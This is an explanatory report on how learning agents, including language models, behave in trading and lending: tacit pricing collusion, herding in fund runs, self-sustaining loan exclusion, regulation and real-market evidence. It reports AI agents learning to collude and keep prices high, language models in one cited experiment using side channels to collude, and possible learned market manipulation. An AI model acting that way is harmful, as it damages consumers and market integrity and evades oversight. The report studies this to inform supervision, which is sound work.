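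Most of these pricing and trading experiments did not let the agents message each other, so they may understate the risk. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

### Training a language model against rivals

A firm could also train a language model by reinforcement learning, which changes its weights. Tran and Yu did this with small open models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B (about 0.6 billion weights). The model plays the same market several times, and training raises the probability of the choices that earned more than average.

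What the model learned depended on its training partner. When trained against copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed amount to its cost whatever its rival did, which gave roughly competitive prices. It learned to keep prices high when trained against a rival that always copied its last price, because the rival would match any cut. When the researchers then paired two copies of this second model, both charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But neither responded when the other cut its price, so either could have earned more by doing so.

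The third partner cheated, undercutting the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half the periods. Against it, the model learned to match each cut. Two copies of this model charged almost the same prices and earned almost the same profits as the previous pair, but a copy that cut its price by 10% now lost money because the other matched the cut. Nobody had trained the model to sustain a cartel with a copy of itself. The result would matter if competing firms used the same trained model. However, it was fragile, since copies enforced high prices in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

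A price war would have been a costlier response, but it would have stopped the cheating and earned the model more. No language model learned this response unaided. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, and in each run the model tried a price war at most 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. When the researchers forced a price war in one out of ten responses, the model learned to start price wars itself. Q-learning agents, which try every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed about 30 times as much experience. A language model's existing habits can therefore keep it from discovering a strategy that a simpler program finds.

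The training also showed that a habit can look like collusion in trading. In one noisy market, copies of Qwen3-0.6B learned to set their order size equal to the asset value given in the prompt. They earned about as much as a cartel would, but they placed the same orders when trading alone. These were small models with limited training, so larger ones may learn strategies that these did not.

### Do different models collude less?

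If collusion depends on agents reasoning alike, a mixture of models should collude less, and the evidence supports this for very different kinds of agent. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model agents that gave weight to future profits charged about 22% more than the competitive price. When the two had access to different data, the markup fell to 7%. When a language model faced a Q-learning agent, prices stayed near the competitive level, and the two had not reached lasting collusion after 1,000 periods. The researchers think the Q-learning agent could not interpret the pricing pattern the language model used to try to signal cooperation. However, 1,000 periods is very short for Q-learning, so more training might have produced a different result.

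Using a mix of language models does not reliably reduce collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) simulated a market with five buyers and five sellers, all of them language models, over 30 rounds. Sellers using different models were not always less prone to collude than sellers using the same one. Models from different companies may have learned similar ideas about pricing from similar text. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a market is safe from collusion because its firms buy their models from different suppliers. Oversight by a simulated regulator did reduce collusion.

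### Herding in a fund

Similar agents can also cause trouble without colluding. They can herd, which means that many of them make the same trade at once because they respond alike, and this can leave them all worse off. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studied herding by having Q-learning agents and language models play the same game.

A fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them must decide whether to redeem their share now, for a certain payment of 1, or stay until the fund's investments pay out. The fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay those who leave, so every payment of 1 uses up assets worth 1.25. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

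(50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W) × 2θ

where θ (theta) is the strength of the economy, on a scale from 0 to 1. At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays receives 1.20 if nobody else redeems but only 0.79 if the other 29 all do. The right decision therefore depends on what the others decide. Below θ = 0.5 it is always better to redeem, and above about 0.77 it is always better to stay. In between, it makes sense to do whatever everyone else does.

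The researchers trained 30 Q-learning agents for 500,000 rounds and repeated this 25 times. The agents always ended up acting together, all redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher. Staying becomes the better choice at about this value if every other investor tosses a coin, which is roughly how the others behave early in training.

The language-model investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528, each of which read a description of the game and decided once. They agreed when θ was very low or very high but split in the middle range, although they had the same prompt and the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero. Their written reasoning showed different expectations of the other investors. For example, some copies expected everyone to stay, while others assumed that each investor was equally likely to redeem or stay. The researchers attribute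 the split to tiny numerical differences between calls to the model, which led the copies to different reasonable arguments.

Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default, so that the fund's investments returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return was unchanged, so the added risk should not have affected investors who care only about averages. The language models barely changed their decisions, but the Q-learning agents began to redeem at values of θ up to about 0.85, where staying was better whatever the others did.

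The cause is the same as in over-pruning. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying earns 1.6 on average, but nothing one time in five. With a learning rate of 0.1, each default cuts an agent's estimate for staying by a tenth, so five in a row reduce it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payment of 1. The chance of five defaults in a row is about one in 3,000, but each value of θ comes up thousands of times in training. If exploration has ended by then, the agent keeps redeeming. Its departure also lowers the return for those who stay, which makes them more likely to leave.

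Over-pruning helped Dou and colleagues' speculators because holding back raised the profits of both, but here each agent's caution hurts the others. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, calls the outcome "lose-lose". When losses were smaller, with investors receiving 0.75 instead of nothing after a default and the average return unchanged, the agents stopped redeeming at values of θ where staying was always better. A slower learning rate only delayed the rush to redeem.

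### Shared models and shared data

The Q-learning agents herded partly because they used the same algorithm and learning rate, saw the same value of θ, and suffered the same defaults at the same time. In another version, without default risk, each agent received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. The agents then stopped herding, with some redeeming while others stayed, although more of them redeemed on average than theory predicts. The full paper shows that these private readings changed the agents' behaviour in this version, although the ECB's summary describes Q-learning agents as unresponsive to them.

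The language models reasoned more alike when they were given private readings. Each investor now redeemed if its reading fell below some cutoff, and expected the others to do the same. At θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, but only because their readings differed. This suggests how sharing both a model and data could produce herding. If 30 firms unknowingly bought the same forecast, each might treat it as private, apply the same cutoff and make the same decision.

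A shared model could also push all its users in the same direction. When the researchers replaced the fund with an abstract choice between "Action A" and "Action B", fewer language models chose the equivalent of redeeming. Anand and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models more averse to risk, and that financial wording brings this out. If they are right, a developer that changed its training could make every fund manager using the model more cautious at once. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Ruaño and Rajan that studies runs more directly, by looking at how withdrawals spread among language models acting as bank depositors.

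The two kinds of agent received different information, which weakens the comparison between them. The language models' prompt contained the payoff formula and the probability of default, whereas the Q-learning agents had to learn both from experience. The language models' weaker reaction to the risk of default may therefore reflect the information they were given as much as how they reason. In a real market nobody knows the true probability of default, and an agent that keeps notes on its losses might become too cautious, much as the Q-learning agents did. The language models made a single decision and kept no notes, so the study could not test this.

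## What can emerge in lending systems that learn from their own decisions?

A learning lender can come to refuse a whole group of good borrowers, discriminate without data on race or sex, or help cause the defaults it predicts. It might also learn to charge more than competition would allow, although the evidence for that comes mainly from other markets. As with trading, most of the research is theory and simulation, but one study includes real loans that a lender approved at random.

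### Late results and missing results

A trading agent often learns within seconds whether an order made money, whereas a lender has to wait months. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), a study of consumer loans at the Australian bank CommBank, records whether each borrower defaulted within five months. By that measure, a lender that changes its approvals in January can't judge the change until June. A fast-growing lender that counts every loan that hasn't yet defaulted as a success will look safer than it is, because many of its loans are new.

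A lender also sees repayment only from the people it approved. Researchers call this problem selective labels, a label being the outcome a model learns to predict. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records of 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub issued 53,367 of these loans, and 8,644 of the borrowers defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid, so these records are consistent with a default rate anywhere from 2% to 89% if LendingClub had approved everyone.

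### How a small error becomes permanent

Suppose a lender approves any group of applicants whose expected default rate is below 10%. One group's true rate is 8%, but six of its first 50 borrowers default, which is 12%. A result at least this bad happens by chance about one time in five. The lender now refuses the whole group, so it gets no new data on these applicants, and its estimate stays at 12% however often it retrains its model. Neither drift nor a bug caused the error, since the borrowers haven't changed and the system is working as designed. As with over-pruning in trading agents, only a pessimistic error lasts, because an overly optimistic lender would keep lending and see the extra defaults.

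The lender can correct its error by approving a small share of the group at random. Suppose 10,000 people in the group apply each year and the lender approves 5% of them. About 40 of these 500 borrowers default. Together with the first 50 loans, that makes 46 defaults in 550, or 8.4%, so the lender starts approving the group again. The combined estimate has about a 6% chance of still being above 10%, but a second year of random approvals reduces that to below 2%.

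The cost depends on how much the lender earns on a repaid loan and loses on a default. If those amounts are $100 and $900, the lender breaks even at a default rate of 10%, so that is a sensible cut-off. At its estimate of 12%, it expects to lose $20 a loan, or $10,000 on the 500 random approvals. At the true rate of 8%, it makes $10,000 on them, and it had been giving up $200,000 a year by refusing everyone. If the estimate had been right, the lender would have lost $10,000 to confirm it, and about 60 people would have a default on their records.

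### Bandits and reinforcement learning in credit

A contextual bandit is a simple form of reinforcement learning for decisions that don't affect one another. The agent observes a context, such as an applicant's income and debts, then chooses an action and learns the reward for that action only. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) relates selective labels to contextual bandits.

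Random approval is the lending version of ε-greedy exploration. *HD-CB* (2025), a paper on bandit methods in general, notes that ε-greedy ignores how confident the agent is in its estimates. An alternative, the upper confidence bound, favours actions whose value is still uncertain. In the example above, an estimate of 12% from 50 loans has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. A lender that subtracted one standard error from the estimate would treat the group's default rate as 7.4% and keep approving. If defaults continued at 12%, it would stop after about 260 loans, because the standard error would by then be too small to justify approval. This assumes the lender sees each loan's result immediately. With a five-month wait and 10,000 applicants a year, it could approve another 4,000 people before it saw the first of their results.

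Full reinforcement learning suits decisions with later consequences. A higher credit limit may increase a customer's spending now and the risk of default next year. In debt collection, an agent might choose each week whether to send a letter, phone, offer smaller payments or wait. An agent that sets interest rates has a further gap in its data because it learns about repayment only from applicants who accept its offer.

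The reward matters as much in lending as in trading. For example, a collections agent rewarded for the money it recovers within a month could learn to put the most pressure on people who pay by borrowing elsewhere. But the research below mostly concerns the simpler decision of whether to approve a loan.

### Exclusion that sustains itself

How strict a lender is at the start can determine what it can learn later. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, simulated a new bank using data on FICO scores, a common American credit score. The bank makes a profit if at least 70% of its borrowers repay. It first lends only to people above a cut-off score, then fits a model to their repayments and uses the model to decide who gets a loan. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were essentially useless, however much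 data the bank had collected. Lower cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that a lender will never reach the best rule if it starts with one that is too strict and each new version refuses everyone the previous version refused. This can happen with learning algorithms that change their decisions only when they make mistakes, because a lender doesn't see its mistake when it refuses someone who would have repaid.

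Their remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of approval and weight each result by one divided by that chance. If the lender approves one in 20 low-scoring applicants, each of those loans counts as 20, so the weighted results represent all applicants. But one unlucky default also counts as 20, which makes estimates from small samples unreliable. The lender can always approve applicants it expects to repay, so it doesn't have to turn away good applicants at random.

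*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay. The lender starts by approving only one of two types of applicant, which makes up 10% of the total. When it retrains its model on the approved applicants' repayments, it keeps refusing the other 90%, although a model trained on everyone's repayments would approve everyone. The example uses a deliberately crude model that can raise one type's score only by lowering the other's, so it shows how bad the problem can get but not its usual severity.

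A lender can also exclude a group because it overestimates how much profits will vary, even if it is right about the average. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) models a mainstream bank that lends only if the risk of a large loss is small enough. Suppose the bank expects a profit of $2 million from lending to a group but allows at most a 5% chance of losing more than $8 million. If profits follow a normal distribution, it can accept a standard deviation of up to about $6.1 million. The true standard deviation is $5 million, but the bank believes it is $7 million and therefore doesn't lend. A subprime lender with the same belief and limit charges enough to double its expected profit, which raises the standard deviation it can accept to about $7.3 million. The group can then borrow only at the higher rate, and because the mainstream bank makes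 no loans to the group, it never learns that its estimate was wrong.

In this model, a temporary subsidy or guarantee solves the problem by covering some of the mainstream bank's possible losses until the bank has seen enough repayments to correct its belief. Competition then brings down the subprime lender's rates. The model is purely theoretical, but it suggests that a public authority could share the cost of exploration with the lender.

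### Discrimination through stand-in variables

A model can discriminate by race even if it has no data on race, because other variables can stand in for it. Suppose 70% of a minority live in one district, compared with 10% of everyone else. If the lender's first few loans in that district go badly by chance, the model may learn to refuse everyone there. It then refuses 70% of the minority and 10% of other applicants, and it collects no more repayment data from the district. Removing the district from the model may not help if other variables, such as the applicant's employer, carry much of the same information.

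Location data are common in credit records. The models in *Hidden Tails*, for example, used each applicant's state and the first three digits of the postal code. Location can stand in for race, but it may also help predict repayment, so its use doesn't show that those models discriminated. If a model learns by itself to rely on a stand-in for race, any resulting discrimination is emergent.

Data from approved loans can misrepresent a lender's fairness. At CommBank, disadvantaged regions accounted for 21.7% of loan applications but only 19.7% of funded loans, so applications from those regions were about 11% less likely to be funded. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, since the applicants may have differed in other ways. But data on funded loans alone would leave out people the bank had turned away. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) therefore recommends measuring fairness on the population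 a model is used on, not the one it was trained on.

### When the model changes the borrowers

A lender's model can misjudge borrowers, but it can also change how they behave, which Juan Perdomo and co-authors called performative prediction in 2020. Applicants may adjust whatever the model measures, for instance by paying down their credit cards before they apply. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (2024) simulates this using real credit data, including the share of their credit limits that people have used. The lender can also affect borrowers directly by charging some of them more than they can afford.

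Suppose a lender charges more when it predicts more defaults, and the higher payments cause some borrowers to default. Suppose also that the actual default rate is 4% plus half the predicted rate. If the lender predicts 12%, it sees 10%. It retrains, predicts 10% and sees 9%, then predicts 9% and sees 8.5%, gradually approaching 8%. At 8%, the prediction is correct and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and co-authors call such a model performatively stable. The model would pass any test of accuracy, even though the lender's prices cause half of the defaults.

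Perdomo and co-authors proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

Here ε measures how much the borrowers' data change when the model changes, and is unrelated to exploration. β measures how strongly a change in the data affects training, and γ measures how sharply the training error curves upwards as the model moves away from its best setting. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.5 in the example. If each extra point of predicted default caused 1.1 points of actual default, the distance would grow by 10% with every retraining.

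Lenders that serve the same borrowers can also destabilise one another's predictions. Piliouras and Yu (2022) proved in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* that when several programs predict the same outcome and also influence it, updating too fast can lead to instability and even mathematical chaos. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses banks competing for the same customers as an example of this kind of setting.

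Valdrighi and colleagues simulated performative prediction and selective labels together. In each of 400 rounds, a lender assessed 100,000 applicants whose credit scores depended partly on its current model. One lender retrained only on approved loans. Another also gave each refused applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities, based on similar people it had approved, and allowed for the worst case within those ranges. The first lender ended up further from the stable model. For example, if an approved borrower has a 60% chance of repaying, and the chance can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of credit score, the second lender would give a refused applicant one unit away a range of 45% to 75%.

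The method requires the lender to know how quickly repayment can change from one applicant to the next, which the lender can't learn from approved loans alone. In one version, the researchers estimated this from a small group of randomly accepted applicants. So even a method designed to cope with missing data may need some random approvals.

### Interest rates above the competitive level

Lenders' pricing programs might learn to keep interest rates high, as sellers' programs did with prices in the simulations described earlier. This could be harder in lending, because a lender may see its rivals' advertised rates but not their offers to individual applicants, so it may not notice when a rival undercuts it. A lender also learns slowly whether a rate was profitable, since that depends on who defaults. The simulations of sellers are therefore only indirect evidence about lenders.

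*Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025) analyses two learning banks that each choose between a high and a low interest rate and between strict and lenient approval. The banks may end up behaving alike, or one may charge more and accept more applicants while the other charges less and accepts fewer. This result does not show whether their rates exceed the competitive level.

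High rates can also have a simpler cause than collusion. In Bouyamourn and Tolbert's model, the subprime lender can charge more because the mainstream bank has wrongly stayed out of the market. A supervisor who found unusually high rates for one group would need to check whether other lenders were refusing that group.

### Retraining and live use

Kilbertus and colleagues say that lenders and other users typically keep a model fixed for a period and then update it with the data from that period, but they cite no survey. Monedo, an online lender studied in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), approved loans fully automatically, but a lender can automate decisions without letting the model update itself.

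This distinction offers less protection in lending than in trading. A lender that retrains its model once a year, and has a committee approve each new version, can still exclude a group permanently if every version learns only from approved loans. The committee would see a model that performs well on every recorded loan. Continuous updating mainly gives people less time to notice a problem. None of these studies followed a real lender through repeated retraining, so they show how exclusion can sustain itself but not how often it does.

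### Testing a learning lender

The most direct test is a control group of applicants approved at random. Monedo, which made very small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applicants this way. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of borrowers it had approved normally. That is about 530 extra bad loans. Kozodoi and colleagues base their profit estimates on a typical loan of $375 at 17% interest, with half the amount due lost in a default. On those figures, the extra bad loans would have cost about $117,000.

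Monedo usually approved between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random group was representative, loans to between 73% and 84% of the people it refused would have gone bad. Most of the refusals were therefore justified, but the other 16% to 27% would have repaid.

Without a control group, a lender can badly misjudge its model. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, a test on previously approved loans predicted that 1.4% of newly approved loans would go bad, when the true figure was about 21%. Their cheaper substitute for random approval uses existing credit scores to guess repeatedly whether refused applicants would have repaid, then averages the results. On Monedo's data, this predicted the model's performance much more accurately than a test on approved loans alone. The worst of the ten training methods they compared was to assume that everyone Monedo had refused would have defaulted,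 which builds past refusals into the new model.

The size of the control group depends on the precision needed. To measure a default rate of 8% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, a lender needs about 700 random loans in each group it wants to check. It could limit the harm by keeping these loans small, though people may repay small loans differently from large ones.

A second test compares the current model with a frozen earlier one. The lender runs both on the same new applicants and identifies those the old model would approve but the new one would refuse. Suppose there are 2,000 of them, and the lender approves 700 at random. If 56 default (8%), the new model has probably learned to refuse profitable borrowers, but if 105 default (15%), it has learned something useful. This test can't find an error that both models share, such as wrongly refusing a group that the lender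 has refused from the start.

After every retraining, the lender should also repeat its checks for disparate outcomes, meaning differences between groups in approvals, interest rates or defaults. It should compare the new version with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version. If a group's approval rate starts at 60% and falls by a fiftieth with each monthly retraining, each change is small, but after a year the rate is 47%. A gap in approvals doesn't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid, so these checks work best alongside a random control group.

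### Credit law in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act treats systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, notes. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop. A lender whose refusals determine its next training data has this kind of problem. It is less clear whether a model retrained once a year counts as continuing to learn.

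The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments now in force, postponed these duties for credit scoring and other stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Omnibus also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could help lenders check for disparate outcomes, since they can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them.

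US federal rules have moved the other way. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, used to support claims of disparate impact. NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, explains disparate impact as liability for practices that look neutral but harm people in a protected group. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the provisions that supported these claims, with effect from 21 July, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

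As with market manipulation, looking for intent is a poor way to judge conduct that a model learned by itself. An analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, points out that disparate-impact liability, which does not require proof of intent, still exists under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. It advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact and to look for stand-in variables. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* adds that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA).

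## Has such behaviour been seen in real markets?

The best evidence of learned collusion outside a simulation comes from German petrol stations, not from a financial market. Few financial firms seem to let a learning program choose its own trades, so there has been little to observe. Outsiders would also have trouble noticing if these programs colluded or manipulated prices.

### Most machine learning in trading predicts prices

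The AFM study examined the algorithms of a sample of Dutch high-frequency trading firms in 2022. Between 80% and 100% of their algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component. This component almost always predicted a price, and people had written the rules for acting on the prediction. A typical model combined hundreds or thousands of measurements, such as the recent price trend and the balance between buy and sell orders.

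The behaviour of these models could change because the firms regularly updated them. But such a model learns from its errors in predicting the price, not from the profit on its orders, so its training gives it no direct signal that a misleading order is profitable. The AFM thought a reinforcement-learning algorithm would probably learn that such orders are profitable if other traders' programs could be misled. It also warned that the prediction models might be easy to mislead because they rely heavily on the order book. Real markets may therefore contain the kind of exploitable traders that researchers had to build into their simulations of manipulation.

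Some firms have used reinforcement learning for narrower jobs. In 2023 the SEC approved a new version of a Nasdaq order type that lets patient investors trade with one another halfway between the bid and the ask, after each order has waited a short time. The wait used to be ten milliseconds for every stock. In the new version, a reinforcement-learning model adjusts the wait for each stock, using more than 140 measurements. The model makes decisions in a real market, but it belongs to the exchange and does not buy or sell anything.

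Some banks have gone further and use reinforcement learning to decide how to split up and time customers' orders. JPMorgan's LOXM became public in 2017, and the Canadian bank RBC launched Aiden in 2020. The customer decides what to trade and how much, and the program chooses the individual orders. This is roughly the same job as that of the simulated sellers that learned to hold back, so that experiment is more relevant to current practice than the ones with speculators. Most of what is known about both systems comes from the banks, which have said little about how the programs behave when they interact.

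### What firms and officials reported in 2025 and 2026

The newest large survey is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Of the 105 that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

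Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% of firms had agents that could act within defined limits and 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy". But few of these agents seem to trade. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned uses. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself.

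These figures are self-reported and describe the participants rather than the whole sector. The categories measure how freely an agent can act, not whether it learns. A firm might count a program that learned to set spreads within fixed limits as an agent with limited autonomy, or might not call it an agent at all. A frozen language model with broad autonomy would be in the 2%.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that 30% of respondents already used agentic AI and another 25% were trying it out. The uses included some trading-related activities, which could mean anything from preparing research to placing orders.

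Officials have become more worried over the past year but have not reported that the harm has happened. In October 2025 Hall told British MPs that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said firms had not yet deployed agentic tools in ways that posed such a risk (CNA, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). In June the deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said trading firms used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*).

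The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. It makes this point while discussing cyber and operational risks, not the conduct of trading agents. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agentic AI in systemically important functions limited, Business Quarter reports. It also warned that agents could put markets under pressure even if each one worked as intended.

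Hall returned to the subject that month. In *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski (2026) writes that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ease with which people can buy and sell. Hall presented the danger as a new form of an old problem, in which someone delegates a task to an agent whose aims differ from their own. According to Legal 500, he did not call for new regulations.

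Traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in that conclusion, but it fits the survey figures.

### Language models trading real money

A few people have already let language models trade with real money. In October 2025 the research company Nof1 began a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures for about two weeks. The models had the same instructions and market data. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four lost roughly 30% to 63%.

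The contest shows that a language model can run a trading account without a person approving each order. It provides little evidence about skill, because the results of one two-week run with borrowed money depend heavily on luck. It provides even less evidence about manipulation, because an account of $10,000 is too small to noticeably move the price of a major cryptocurrency, so a model had almost no chance to learn how its own orders affected the market. The contest also did not test whether the models were responding to one another.

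### German petrol stations

The strongest field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), a study of German petrol prices by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu. Pricing software was widely available to German stations by mid-2017. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to the competition authority almost immediately, so the researchers had a detailed price history for each station, but they didn't know which stations had bought the software.

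The researchers inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in behaviour. For each station, they measured how often it changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. They then tested every possible date to find the one at which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If a station went from five price changes a day to nine in June 2017, the cause could be a new manager. But if it also began to respond to rivals much faster at about the same time, software is a more likely explanation. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the three measures changed sharply at around the same time. Many of these changes came in the middle of 2017, when the researchers expected firms to be adopting the software.

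Simply comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might buy software when it expects its profits to change. The researchers therefore used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt. A head office's decision to introduce software across its network affects a station in Bremen but probably has little to do with competition on that station's street. This method fails if the brand raised its stations' margins in some other way at the same time.

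On average, adoption raised margins by about 9%, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. Software that merely predicted demand better should have raised margins at stations without one too. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted, but rose by 28% when both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would be a little over 2 cents.

Margins began to rise only about a year after adoption. If the software had come with a rule to charge more, they should have risen at once. The researchers think the delay fits algorithms that gradually learned not to undercut each other.

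The delay may instead have occurred because station owners needed a year to learn the software, or because the supplier changed it. If both stations in an area bought from the same supplier, the supplier's design could have weakened competition without either program learning to do so. The researchers could not inspect the programs or make one station cut its price to see how the other responded. The study is therefore good evidence that competition weakened when both rivals adopted software, but weaker evidence that the programs learned to punish price cuts.

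Petrol retailing is the nearest real case because it shares most features of the simulations: a few rivals, frequent price changes and programs that respond to one another. But a petrol station sells a standard product to drivers who can't easily go far for a better price, and it can read its rival's price on a sign. In a busy share market, many firms compete, orders are usually anonymous and prices move constantly for reasons unrelated to any one rival. A new competitor can also start quoting prices without having to build a site nearby. The comparison is closer for thinly traded assets with only a few market makers.

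Human market makers have colluded. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never used odd eighths of a dollar in their quotes. If every quote is a multiple of a quarter, the spread can't be narrower than 25 cents. After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest shares began to use odd eighths and spreads fell sharply. The US Justice Department later brought a case against 24 dealers, who settled. These dealers could talk to one another, and some had pressed others not to narrow the spread, so the collusion was not purely tacit.

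### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. In a report that September, the SEC and the derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the fall to interactions between automated traders, an explanation that doesn't require any of them to have been learning.

At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts, then resold them, largely to one another, to limit their own risk. This raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. For example, if 20,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program's target for the next would be 1,800. If volume then doubled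 because traders were reselling the same contracts, the target would rise to 3,600, although no new investors had arrived to buy them.

High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused futures trading for five seconds. The futures price steadied when trading resumed, but many individual shares were still falling as other firms withdrew, and some trades went through at one cent a share.

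Later research partly changed this account. Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues (2017) found that the most active high-frequency traders in the futures market did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This is consistent with harm arising from the interaction between agents, since habits that worked on ordinary days made the fall worse. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen (2019) gave more weight to a breakdown in the trading between related markets that normally brings in buyers from elsewhere.

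The Flash Crash is a real example of emergent behaviour without learning, so a supervisor can't conclude from a sudden crash alone that learning agents caused it.

### Enforcement cases

The AFM found no algorithm in its sample that had learned to manipulate or collude, which is unsurprising because it found none that used reinforcement learning. Published accounts of the Bank of England's survey and warnings describe no such case either. None of these sources is a search of enforcement records, so they do not rule out such a case.

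The best-known enforcement cases over algorithmic manipulation involve programs that people designed for that purpose. In 2014 the SEC fined Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm, $1 million for using a program it called Gravy to flood the market with orders in the last seconds of the trading day and influence closing prices. In 2015 a US jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, after the programmer who wrote his software testified about what Coscia had asked for. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty to spoofing that included orders placed on the day of the Flash Crash. In each case, investigators could look for a person's instructions, which may not exist for a strategy that an agent has learned.

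### Why a lack of cases is weak evidence

A case becomes public only if somebody notices the behaviour, traces it to a learning agent and has a law to apply. Tacit collusion may not meet the last condition, because a supervisor could find two agents keeping their spreads wide but have no offence to charge if the firms had made no agreement.

The behaviour is also hard to notice. Assad and her co-authors could infer which stations used software because their data linked every price to a named station. Public share-market data usually show prices and quantities but not the firm or algorithm behind each order. One firm may run many algorithms in the same share, and several firms' orders may reach the exchange through one broker. Supervisors can obtain more data than outsiders, including algorithm identifiers in some order records, but an identifier doesn't show whether the algorithm learned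 its strategy.

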